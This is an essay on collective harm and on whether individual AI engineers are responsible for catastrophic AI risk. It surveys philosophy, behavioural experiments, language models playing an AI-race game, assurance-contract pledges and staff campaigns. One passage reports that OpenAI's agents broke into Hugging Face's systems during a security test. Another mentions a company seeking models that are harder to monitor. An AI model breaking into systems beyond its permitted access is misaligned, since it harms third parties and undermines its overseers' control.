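Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died. Parfit usually judged acts by the difference they make, but he used this case to show that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

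Parfit limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the shooting, this group is the two gunmen. Without this limit, the set could also include the acts of a dancer in another city who didn't help to kill the man, because he would have lived if the gunmen and the dancer had all acted differently.

His answer also works for the ten AI developers who would all fail in exactly the same circumstances. The risk of catastrophe would fall if all ten withdrew, but not if only nine did. The smallest group that could lower the risk by withdrawing is all ten, so each developer belongs to it.

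The answer is less clear for the farmers above the aquifer, which collapses if 501 or more of them pump. If 600 pump, any 100 of them could have saved it by stopping, and there is no reason to single out one group of 100 over another.

The answer fails completely in a case called the Harmless Torturers. A thousand people each turn a dial up by one notch, which increases the electric current through a victim by too little to feel. By the last notch, the victim is in agony. If a group of torturers could have spared him by leaving the dial alone, the group could have spared him just as well with one member fewer, so that member isn't part of the smallest group that could have spared him. The same is then true of each remaining member in turn. Nefsky writes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit later admitted that his principles for choosing the group's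 members excluded the acts he wanted to include.

Nefsky also thinks that identifying the group's members wouldn't be enough. A torturer can say that his notch made no difference to the pain, so he was never one of the people who caused it. To answer him, Parfit would have to explain why belonging to the group makes an act wrong when the act contributes nothing to the harm.

### Complicity in a shared project

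In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz used people's intentions to decide who belongs to the group. On his account, people act together when each intends to do their part in a shared project. Each of them is then accountable for what the project causes, whether or not they intended it.

Kutz imagines two friends having a picnic. While one is fetching the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The friend at the car did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks she owes the gardener something, such as an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic was hers too.

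An AI company resembles the picnic quite closely. Its employees share a project, and it could cause a catastrophe that none of them intended. But unlike the friend at the car, they can foresee the danger. Kutz's account is harder to apply to the whole industry, because rival companies have no joint project. He accepts that many harms come from people who share no aim, such as drivers who damage the climate.

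Nefsky points out that being accountable for a harm isn't the same as having acted wrongly, as the picnic shows. She also doubts that Kutz's account covers the torturers. Suppose one of them turns the dial for $50, once he is satisfied that it won't affect the victim's pain. He intends to earn $50 without harming anyone, so it is hard to say that he intends to do his part in torture.

An engineer can't easily deny that she is complicit, because her work plainly helps her company build its models, whether or not it changes the probability of a catastrophe. The difficulty is that complicity gives her a reason to leave even if her staying makes everyone safer. If she leaves only to avoid being held accountable, she is protecting herself rather than the people who might die.

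### Fairness to those who refrain

Suppose 100 engineers have each resigned, giving up $300,000 a year, so that the world has more time to prepare for dangerous AI. A colleague who stays in her job also benefits from the extra time but gives up nothing. This may seem unfair to the 100 who left, even if her resignation would add no more time. The philosopher Garrett Cullity makes an argument of this kind, that people should do their share when others are already doing what the whole group ought to do.

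Glover had rejected such arguments. Suppose eight people want to get a car up a hill, and six are enough to push it. If two of the eight sit down, the other six have to push harder, and they can fairly complain. But when someone stays home instead of voting, the other voters don't have to do any more work. Glover thought it was petty to object to one person's gain when the others lose nothing.

Nefsky thinks he misunderstood the complaint, which is that some people leave others to do a job that belongs to all of them. She raises a different objection, using the case of an adult beside the car who has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others have no less to do, so it would be strange to call pushing his fair share of the work. He may owe the others something, such as a useful job he can manage, but he doesn't owe them pointless effort.

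Fairness gives an engineer a reason to resign in particular only if resigning helps. If fairness required only equal sacrifice, she could match her former colleagues' sacrifice by staying in her job and burning the extra $300,000, which would do nothing about the danger.

Cullity also accepts that there is no unfairness until some people have begun to do their part. His argument might persuade an engineer to leave after a hundred others have left, but it gives the first engineer no reason to leave.

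### George's integrity

In 1973, Bernard Williams introduced George, the chemist who can have a job researching chemical and biological weapons. In his version, George opposes such weapons, but he has poor health and small children and is struggling to find work. An older colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research more eagerly. If George takes the job, he can support his family and the weapons will probably arrive later.

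Someone who judges acts only by their results will find George's choice easy, because every result favours taking the job. Williams thought it shouldn't be easy. He held that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, beyond their responsibility for what they fail to stop others from doing. If George had to abandon his convictions whenever another person's plans made it useful to do so, other people's projects would determine how he lived.

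The people who would die because George refused could object. In the earlier example, his research would kill 1,000 people and the other chemist's would kill 1,100, so by refusing he would keep his integrity and 100 more people would die. If the engineer with a careless replacement left, she would raise the probability of catastrophe by 3 in a million, which amounts to 24,000 expected deaths.

Williams accepted that Jim should probably kill one person to save 19, so he didn't think integrity always comes first. But he gave no rule for deciding when harm to others outweighs it, so an engineer can't tell from his argument whether 24,000 expected deaths are enough reason for her to stay.

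### Helping without being decisive

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that reasons such as fairness and complicity aren't enough by themselves. Some apply only if the act helps to bring about the result. Others support the wrong act. For example, if the reason to pour water into Parfit's cart is to express concern for the thirsty men, people could do that by keeping their water and holding up a banner.

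The philosophers Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to avoid both problems. On their view, a person takes part in relieving the men's thirst by adding water to the cart, as long as enough others do too. The person needs no special intention, and a banner wouldn't count.

They also thought that people could have a reason not to take part in a group that would cause harm, even if the group is merely possible. Nefsky objects that people would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because there would be a fatal crush if everyone in the city did so at once. She thinks they could fix this by counting only groups that might really form.

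She finds it harder to see why adding to something should matter if it achieves nothing. Her example involves two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Suppose someone has already put in $8, enough for two bars, and the only other person there has one dollar. Adding that dollar would increase the amount of money in the machine, which is what will feed the hikers, but they would get two bars with or without it.

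In 2017 Nefsky proposed that an act can help to bring about a result without being pivotal. It can help if, when the person acts, the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way, and might happen partly because enough do.

In the library example, the library will stay open if 200 residents sign a petition. While nobody knows how many will sign, the library could still close for lack of signatures or stay open because of them, so each signature can help. The library would have stayed open without the 300 signatures, out of 900, that one volunteer collected, but on this view she still helped if she collected them while the outcome was undecided. If the council had already promised to keep the library open regardless, her signatures would have been superfluous.

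This explains why people feel they contributed to an election victory even when their candidate wins by thousands of votes. It also applies to the engineer. She gives the catastrophe a 30% chance, and whether it happens may depend partly on how many people work on dangerous systems.

It is less clear that helping gives her much of a reason. Nefsky accepts that the reason is weaker when the contribution is smaller or the result is nearly settled, but an act also has little expected value in those conditions. Richard, who prints T-shirts, must sell 18,001 before he prints more, and it is barely possible that he will. A customer who buys one can therefore help to bring about a larger print run, but a larger run is so unlikely that the reason not to buy is very weak. When the expected value is substantial, as with the engineer's 8,000 deaths, she already has a strong reason without Nefsky's account.

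Nefsky's account also has a problem when other people could act but won't. Suppose 10,000 people each have a pint of water, and 9,999 of them don't intend to give theirs away. They might change their minds, so the remaining person's pint can still help in Nefsky's sense, but giving it away looks pointless. This suggests a person's reason to contribute depends on whether others are willing to.

Nefsky's conditions also depend on what counts as acting in the same way. Pouring in a drop and pouring in a pint are both donations of water, but if each of the 10,000 people gave only a drop, the men would still be thirsty. Similarly, an engineer could claim that taking one afternoon off helps to slow a dangerous project. Nefsky can reply that a larger contribution gives a stronger reason. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large a contribution has to be before it could make a difference if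 everyone made it.

### Responsibility after the event

If eleven committee members vote unanimously for a plan that ends in disaster, each can truthfully say that the plan would have passed without their vote, but few people would conclude that nobody was responsible.

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility in such cases. They ask how many other things would have had to be different for a person's act to become pivotal:

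responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + smallest number of changes that would make the act pivotal)

If the plan passes by 6 votes to 5, each vote for it is pivotal without any other vote changing, so each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. If it passes by 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch before one vote became pivotal, so each voter's responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 1/6. The responsibilities add up to 6 after the close vote and to less than 2 after the unanimous one, so they aren't shares of a whole.

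The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does divide the whole result among the contributors. It is calculated as if the members who voted for the plan arrived one at a time in a random order. The plan passes when the sixth arrives, so that person gets all the credit or blame for that order. Each person's share is the average over every possible order. With eleven supporters, that share is 1/11, because each has a 1 in 11 chance of arriving sixth.

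| Result of the vote | Marginal effect of one vote for the plan | Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 7–4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The Shapley value can divide a risk as well. Ten developers with an independent 10% risk each create a total risk of 65.1%, so each developer's share is about 6.5 percentage points. If one of them stopped while the others carried on, the risk would fall by only 3.9 points. With thirty such developers, each one's share is 3.2 points and its marginal effect is 0.5. A government that wanted to charge developers for all the risk they create together could use the shares, because marginal effects would leave most of the risk unassigned.

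But a person who used either measure to decide what to do could make things worse. Suppose a committee member expects a harmful plan to pass by 6 votes to 5 with her support. She could stop it by changing her vote, so her responsibility would be 1. If she instead persuaded the five opponents to vote for it too, her responsibility would fall to 1/6, but the plan would still pass and would be harder to reverse.

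Chockler and Halpern also defined a person's blame as the responsibility the person could expect to have, given what they knew when they acted. If a member thinks that an 11–0 vote and a 6–5 vote are equally likely, her blame for supporting the plan is the average of 1/6 and 1, or about 0.58. This measure accounts for her uncertainty, but not for how harmful the plan is or what she would give up by opposing it.

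The Shapley value can't guide a decision either. If five people rescue Parfit's trapped miners when four could have done it, the Shapley value credits the fifth with 20 lives, even though she added nothing to the rescue and could have saved ten people elsewhere.

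## Do people behave differently when they believe they are not decisive?

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, served six years in prison. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Economists call this argument the replacement excuse when people use it to justify something they would otherwise think wrong. Whether or not the argument is sound, experimenters can test whether people act on it by changing how much a person's choice affects the outcome while keeping the reward the same.

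### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. They first saw a video of mice dying this way, and they knew that the researchers would carry out their decisions. The other 128 were put in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and each person chose without talking to the others. Anyone who chose killing got €10, and a single such choice killed all eight mice.

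Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill for money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. If the group had no effect on people's choices, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. Fewer than half of the mice died when people decided alone, but all 128 died when people decided in groups, because every group had at least one member who took the money.

Most of those extra deaths came from the rule, not from a change in people's behaviour. If group members had been no more willing to kill than people deciding alone, all eight would still have refused only 0.7% of the time (0.54⁸).

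A group member was pivotal only if the other seven all chose to spare the mice. The researchers asked each member how likely this was. About half said 10% or less, and a quarter said more than 35%. Given how people actually chose, the chance was about 0.2%. The less likely people thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they chose to kill.

Someone who put their chance of being pivotal at 10% could expect to save 0.8 mice by refusing (10% of eight), almost as many as someone deciding alone. At the true probability, the expected saving was about one sixtieth of a mouse. Many people may therefore have refused because they greatly overestimated their influence. Assuming a particular spread of moral feeling among the participants, Falk and colleagues calculate that nearly everybody who weighs consequences would choose to kill if everyone's beliefs were accurate. A minority would still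 refuse, since 17.9% of the people who were certain they weren't pivotal turned the money down.

The link between beliefs and choices doesn't prove that the beliefs came first. People who want the money may assume that everyone else wants it too, or they may report a low chance of being pivotal to excuse themselves. In a later version of the experiment, Falk and colleagues checked for such excuses by asking 87 outsiders, who had nothing to justify, to make the same estimate. On average, their answers were close to the participants'. This makes a general bias towards excuses less likely, but people could still have been projecting their own wishes onto others.

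The researchers had bought the mice from laboratories that had no use for them and would otherwise have gassed them. Participants learned this only afterwards, so they could not have used it as an excuse.

### When the outcome is already settled

The later version replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People chose between keeping €10 and having the researchers donate €15. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. Another 120 people decided in groups of eight, and the researchers cancelled a group's entire €120 donation if anyone in it kept the money. Of these people, 58.3% kept it, and all 15 groups lost their donation.

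Falk and colleagues then gave many of the participants the same choice again, unannounced. The share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members now knew that their donation had failed, and by less than one point among people deciding alone. Group members whose estimate of their own influence had fallen were more likely to keep the money the second time. They may also have felt it was unfair to give up €10 when others in the group had not.

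In a third version, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. 153 of them chose after someone in their group had already cancelled the donation, and 145 of those 153 took the money.

| Situation, first round | Share who took the money |
|---|---|
| Mouse, deciding alone | 46.0% |
| Mice, group of eight | 58.6% |
| Charity, deciding alone | 39.7% |
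| Charity, group of eight | 58.3% |
| Charity, first in the group to choose | 43.3% |
| Charity, after someone else cancelled the donation | 94.8% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that people act differently when they can't change the outcome, because these participants knew for certain that they couldn't. But their choice to take the €10 was also the easiest to defend, since turning it down would have helped no child.

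The hypothetical AI engineer is more like the people who chose first, because she can't know that the outcome is settled. People who chose first kept the money about as often as people deciding alone, even though seven others could still cancel the donation. In the second round, after nearly all the groups had lost their donation, 76.7% of those who chose first kept the money.

In both experiments, most people who took the money in a group would probably have taken it alone. If people are no more willing to kill eight mice than one, the group setting accounts for at least a fifth of those who chose to kill (12.6 of the 58.6 percentage points). For the rest, the money may have been reason enough. Money could also be reason enough for AI engineers who say that the technology is "happening anyway".

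An earlier version of the study, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2016), let people choose the probability that their own mouse would die. They received that percentage of €20, so a 30% chance of killing the mouse paid €6. More than 30% of participants chose a probability between 0 and 100%, and they took longer to decide than people who chose 0 or 100%. Fewer people guaranteed their mouse's survival than when they could only kill it or spare it.

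Falk and Szech suggest that a gamble lets people take some money and keep a good opinion of themselves, but some participants may have just wanted a compromise. If a mere chance of doing harm feels more acceptable, an engineer may find a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe easier to accept than its 8,000 expected deaths would suggest.

### Social norms and markets

The replacement excuse may work less well when people agree that an act is wrong. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) found that people were more inclined to do something selfish if someone else could do it instead, but only when no social norm condemned it. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

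This could fit the mouse experiment. Nearly half the participants killed a mouse when the decision was entirely theirs, so there may not have been a strong norm against it. Coxon and Hubinger made different choices about working at an AI company, which suggests there is no settled norm against that either.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway may also weaken the norms that would limit its use. In a preliminary draft on choices between money and carbon emissions, Danzer and Holzmann report that the excuse changed how common people thought selfish behaviour was and how acceptable they thought others found it. An engineer who often hears colleagues say that someone else would do the job might come to think that nobody objects to doing it.

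Markets give people many opportunities to use the excuse that their choice makes no difference, because a trader who refuses a deal can expect a competitor to accept it. In a 2013 experiment, Falk and Szech found that about 46% of people deciding alone would let a mouse die for €10, compared with about 76% of people trading in a market. They concluded that markets erode moral values.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the experiment's main result but disputed the explanation. The people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had chosen repeatedly. In further tests, they found that the repetition, not the market, caused the change. This objection doesn't apply to the first-round results of the later mouse and charity experiments, in which people made one choice whether alone or in a group.

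The 2013 experiment also left out an important possibility, that a willing trader makes the sales others refuse, because each trader could trade only one unit. Suppose there are ten buyers and ten traders, and nine of the traders refuse to sell a harmful product. If each trader can sell only one, only one is sold. If each can sell ten, the willing trader can supply all ten buyers, and the other nine achieve nothing by refusing.

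In *Morals in multi-unit markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) report that morals eroded fully in markets where traders could trade several units, but not where each could trade only one. People's views of what is acceptable eroded only partly, so traders in these markets may do things that many of them still think wrong.

The result doesn't show how much of this came from the replacement excuse. In a market like the one with ten sellers, the least scrupulous trader can determine how much harm is done even if no other trader has a change of mind. An AI company with plenty of money and computing power could have the same effect by taking over work a more cautious rival gives up.

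### Groups that must reach a target

People deciding about mice or a donation could take the money without being harmed by the result. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested what people do when failure would hurt them too. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could contribute €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. The group had to collect €120, an average of €20 per person. If it fell short, its members faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of losing everything they had kept, with ten groups at each risk level.

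| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Average collected | Groups that reached €120 | Each person expects to keep, if all give €20 | Each person expects to keep, if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €118 | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €92 | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €73 | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

People gave more when disaster was more likely, so believing that a disaster is likely doesn't necessarily make them give up. But when the chance of disaster was 90%, half the groups still missed the target. On average, they would have kept five times as much money if everyone had paid their share as they would have if no one had paid. Groups facing a 10% chance missed the target too, but this mattered little because they would have done best by ignoring it.

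In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a disaster. Most groups succeeded when they knew the exact amount needed, but cooperation collapsed when it could lie anywhere in a wide range. In a 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often still succeeded if the range was narrow.

Suppose ten people will each lose €15 unless they collect enough money. If they know they need €150 and have €149, whoever gives the last euro avoids losing €15. If the target could be any whole number of euros from 101 to 200 with equal probability, each extra euro in that range lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the giver and €1.50 to the whole group.

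Uncertainty about the threshold therefore gives each contribution some influence, as it did for the farmers above the aquifer, but it can also remove the selfish reason to contribute. Nobody knows how much preparation would make advanced AI safe, so developers are more like the groups with an uncertain threshold. Developers who care only about themselves may contribute too little even if they believe their contribution helps.

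### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game with a prize for beating an opponent, which Milinski's game lacked. Its main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe, move one and a half steps and earn slightly more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved further won £2, and players who tied shared it.

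Only a winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

These are a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, if each player makes the same choice throughout. The last column shows what people did from the second round on.

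| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £2.19 | £0.11 | £1.22 | 64.0% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.97 | £0.11 | £0.54 | 55.8% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.24 | £0.11 | £0.14 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, choosing Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival gives a higher payoff, and both players do much better if both choose Safe. The researchers had predicted fewer Unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either.

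People may have chosen Unsafe so often at 90% partly because they could mix the two options. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback. That would be worth £1.99 on average, compared with £1.18 for sharing the prize safely.

People responded more clearly to their rivals' choices. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This resembles the mutual suspicion in the formal race models.

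The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

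Each player's Unsafe choices put only that player's earnings at risk. The experiment therefore tests whether competition makes people gamble with their own money, not whether they will endanger everyone because they think their own effect is small. Players in Milinski's game shared a danger but had no rival to beat. AI companies face both a shared danger and rivals, and none of these experiments combines the two.

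The players were also strangers competing for £2, while an engineer might give up $300,000 a year by resigning. A large salary makes refusing harder, but the possible harm is also far greater, so we can't tell from the stakes which way her behaviour would differ. Unlike an anonymous player, she can discuss her doubts with colleagues, and she may care what they think of her.

Engineers also choose where they work, whereas the experimenters assigned each person a version of the game. If the people most worried about AI leave a company or never apply, those who remain will seem less worried, even if the job hasn't changed anyone's mind. A survey of staff couldn't separate this effect from the replacement excuse.

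### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared 340 of the human players with seven language models that had played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human rate, at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models chose Unsafe more often, at rates from 73% to 83%.

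Pham and colleagues then used a computer program to sort the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, but all 60 of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two. Repeated runs of one model would be expected to vary less than hundreds of different people, but this uniformity means that one copy's choice can be good evidence of what another copy will do, as with the two identical executives. If rival companies let copies of one model decide how fast to develop AI, those decisions might be much more closely correlated than the decisions of human executives.

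The models' choices may not show how cautious they are. Pham and colleagues tested how well a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and expected earnings only 16.7% of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each option, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%. In another test, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and its choices varied with the story around the game only when P stood for Safe.

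The seven models in the main comparison may follow the game better than Qwen2.5-7B does. Until someone tests them the same way, nobody can tell whether GPT-5-nano's low figure comes from weighing the risk, losing track of the score or preferring the word "Safe".

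## When do people acting together gain influence that none has alone?

In the Bonn experiment, each group of eight could have saved its mice if all its members had refused the money, but they had no way to agree to do so. AI engineers can talk to their colleagues, and a large group of engineers is much harder for a company to replace than one.

### Replacing half the staff

Suppose a company has 1,000 research staff and can recruit and train ten extra people a month from outside the AI industry. If one engineer leaves, her replacement starts a month later, and the company loses one month of work. If 500 leave on the same day, the company is still 140 people short three years later. By then it has lost an average of 23 months of work for each person who left.

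The earlier worked estimate assumed that others would do three-quarters of a departing engineer's work. The table uses this hiring rate instead and keeps the estimate's other assumptions.

| People who leave together | Months of work lost per person | Fall in the probability of catastrophe, per million | Sum of their effects if each is calculated alone, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
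| 50 | 3 | 20 | 7 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 73 | 13 |
| 500 | 23 | about 1,600 | 67 |

If 500 engineers leave the company together, the dangerous system arrives about a month later, and the risk falls by more than 20 times the sum of the reductions each would achieve by leaving alone. Calculating the effect of one engineer leaving means assuming that the other 499 stay, so the company has only one post to fill. Even if all 500 are right that leaving alone would achieve almost nothing, they would be mistaken to infer that leaving together would achieve as little.

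A group's effect can also be smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects. Suppose a company releases a model only if all ten of its safety reviewers approve. When the other nine approve, any one reviewer can stop the release by refusing. Those ten individual effects add up to ten stopped releases, but if all ten reviewers refuse, they still stop only one. Unlike engineers whose employer can replace them, reviewers with a veto don't need others to join them.

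The hiring rate is invented, but AI companies seem to depend on people with scarce skills. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, quotes a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. Both pieces argue that staff should use their power, and neither measures how quickly a company would recover.

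### A pledge that binds only if enough people sign

An engineer may be willing to stop work with 499 colleagues but not alone. If the other 499 feel the same, they may all keep working because none of them can be sure the others would stop. An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if the project reaches its funding target.

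At the company with 1,000 research staff, it could work like this:

1. Organisers write a pledge to stop all work on making models more capable if at least 500 of the staff sign by 1 March. They also state what the company must do before the signers will return.
2. A lawyer outside the company collects the signatures, checks that the signers work there and keeps their names secret.
3. On 1 March the lawyer counts the signatures. If there are 499 or fewer, the lawyer destroys the list and nobody has to do anything.
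4. If there are 500 or more, the pledge binds, and all the signers stop work on the same day.

If too few people sign, the engineer keeps her salary and her employer never learns that she signed. If she resigned alone, she would give up $300,000 a year to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.13 in a million.

Her signature could also achieve much more than her resignation. Suppose she thinks the number of colleagues who will sign is equally likely to be anything from 400 to 599. There is a 1 in 200 chance that exactly 499 others sign, in which case her signature triggers the stoppage. If the company never gave way, the stoppage would lower the risk by about 1,600 in a million, so her signature would lower it by 8 in a million on average, 60 times as much as resigning alone. Signing would also give her about a 50% chance of losing her pay. If she expects only 100 people to sign, a stoppage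 is very unlikely, so signing would put almost none of her pay at risk and would barely lower the risk of catastrophe.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a version of the pledge in which the organisers pay the signers a small sum if too few people sign. This gives people a reason to sign even when they expect the pledge to fail, which makes it more likely to succeed.

### How the pledge could fail

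Once the pledge binds, any signer would be better off going back to work while the others stayed out. The Free State Project, an American libertarian campaign, asked people to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. Colleagues could more easily notice who had returned to the office, and each could pay a deposit that they would lose by returning early.

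The threshold could also be too low or too high. If it were 50, the company could fill all the posts within five months, and the signers would have lost their jobs to lower the risk by 20 in a million. If it were 900, any 101 people could defeat the pledge by not signing. A threshold of 500 works if 600 people are willing to stop, but the organisers may not know how many are willing unless they run an anonymous survey first. They would also need to know who is willing, since 50 people who run the company's largest training runs might matter more than 500 others.

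Fear of retaliation may stop people from signing a pledge. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, and Astral Codex Ten later wrote that the accusations seemed to be false. The dispute did not involve a pledge, but colleagues who watched it may hesitate to sign one.

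American law gives some protection to two or more workers who act together over working conditions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff could start with the prospect of AI automating their own jobs, because that is clearly a workplace issue. A strike purely about human extinction probably wouldn't have the same protection. Companies can sometimes permanently replace even lawful strikers, so strikers depend more on being hard to replace than on the law.

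Finally, a stoppage at one company leaves its rivals free to continue, so staff at two companies could make their pledges depend on each other. In the blog's example, OpenAI wants its researchers to build a kind of model that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic might build it first. The OpenAI staff ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they say yes, both groups can refuse without helping the other company. But such a deal may be on the edge of what the law allows, and Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

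By early December 2026, no news outlet seems to have reported a strike or a binding conditional pledge by research staff at a leading AI company. But a group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff is helping employees who want to organise. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report that people at both companies disagree about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and that some researchers want a pause in training.

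Before Sofia Liguori resigned as an engineer at Google DeepMind in October over its military work, she organised a demonstration and used her sick leave and holiday to stop working in protest. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as concluding, "We should have gone on strike this year."

People outside the companies have protested too. Campaign groups called a national walkout for 20 October, and in November an activist began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Outside protesters can embarrass a company or pressure politicians, but they can't withhold work that the company needs.

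### Three staff campaigns

The best-known campaigns by AI staff show what large groups have asked for and what happened next, though none of them was an assurance contract.

| Campaign | Demand | Who joined | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and never build technology for war | About 4,000 signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI for weapons |
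| OpenAI, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed, and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave | Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development | 1,171 employees of several AI companies, later more than 1,300 | Several company heads called for slower development in September |

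Google's staff probably changed their company's decision. The head of its cloud business reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But other contractors took over the work, so the campaign had much less effect on the Pentagon than on Google. The change at Google did not last. The company dropped its rule against weapons in 2025 and announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026.

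The OpenAI staff's threat to quit is the clearest example of group influence, and Brookings credits the staff with bringing Altman back. They had several advantages that people trying to stop AI development would lack. Nearly all of them joined, the board could meet their demand at once, and Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they could have quit without giving up their careers. They also had a financial motive, because a planned sale of staff shares was at risk. The threat was not the only cause of Altman's return, since investors were also pressing for it and one of the directors who had dismissed him signed the staff's letter.

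The OpenAI staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, where they could have continued much the same research. The threat had force because the board would have lost its company. The same power could support or obstruct a slowdown. If a future board halted a dangerous project, staff who wanted to continue could make it give way by threatening to leave.

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support the development of "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but promised nothing about their own work. Signing therefore required little sacrifice, and the signers include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, meaning that everyone knows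 it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer who privately wants a slowdown might think she is the only one. She can see from a public list of 1,171 names that she isn't, but not how many of those people would give up a month's pay.

The order of events doesn't show that the letter caused the executives' calls in September. Amodei had signed the letter himself, so it is hard to count him as someone his staff later persuaded. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Amodei published his essay four days later.

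The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leaders agreed after Coxon resigned. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months, and he gave AI's rapid progress since the summer as his first reason. He might have written the same essay if Coxon had not resigned, though perhaps not in the same week.

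### Resigning in public

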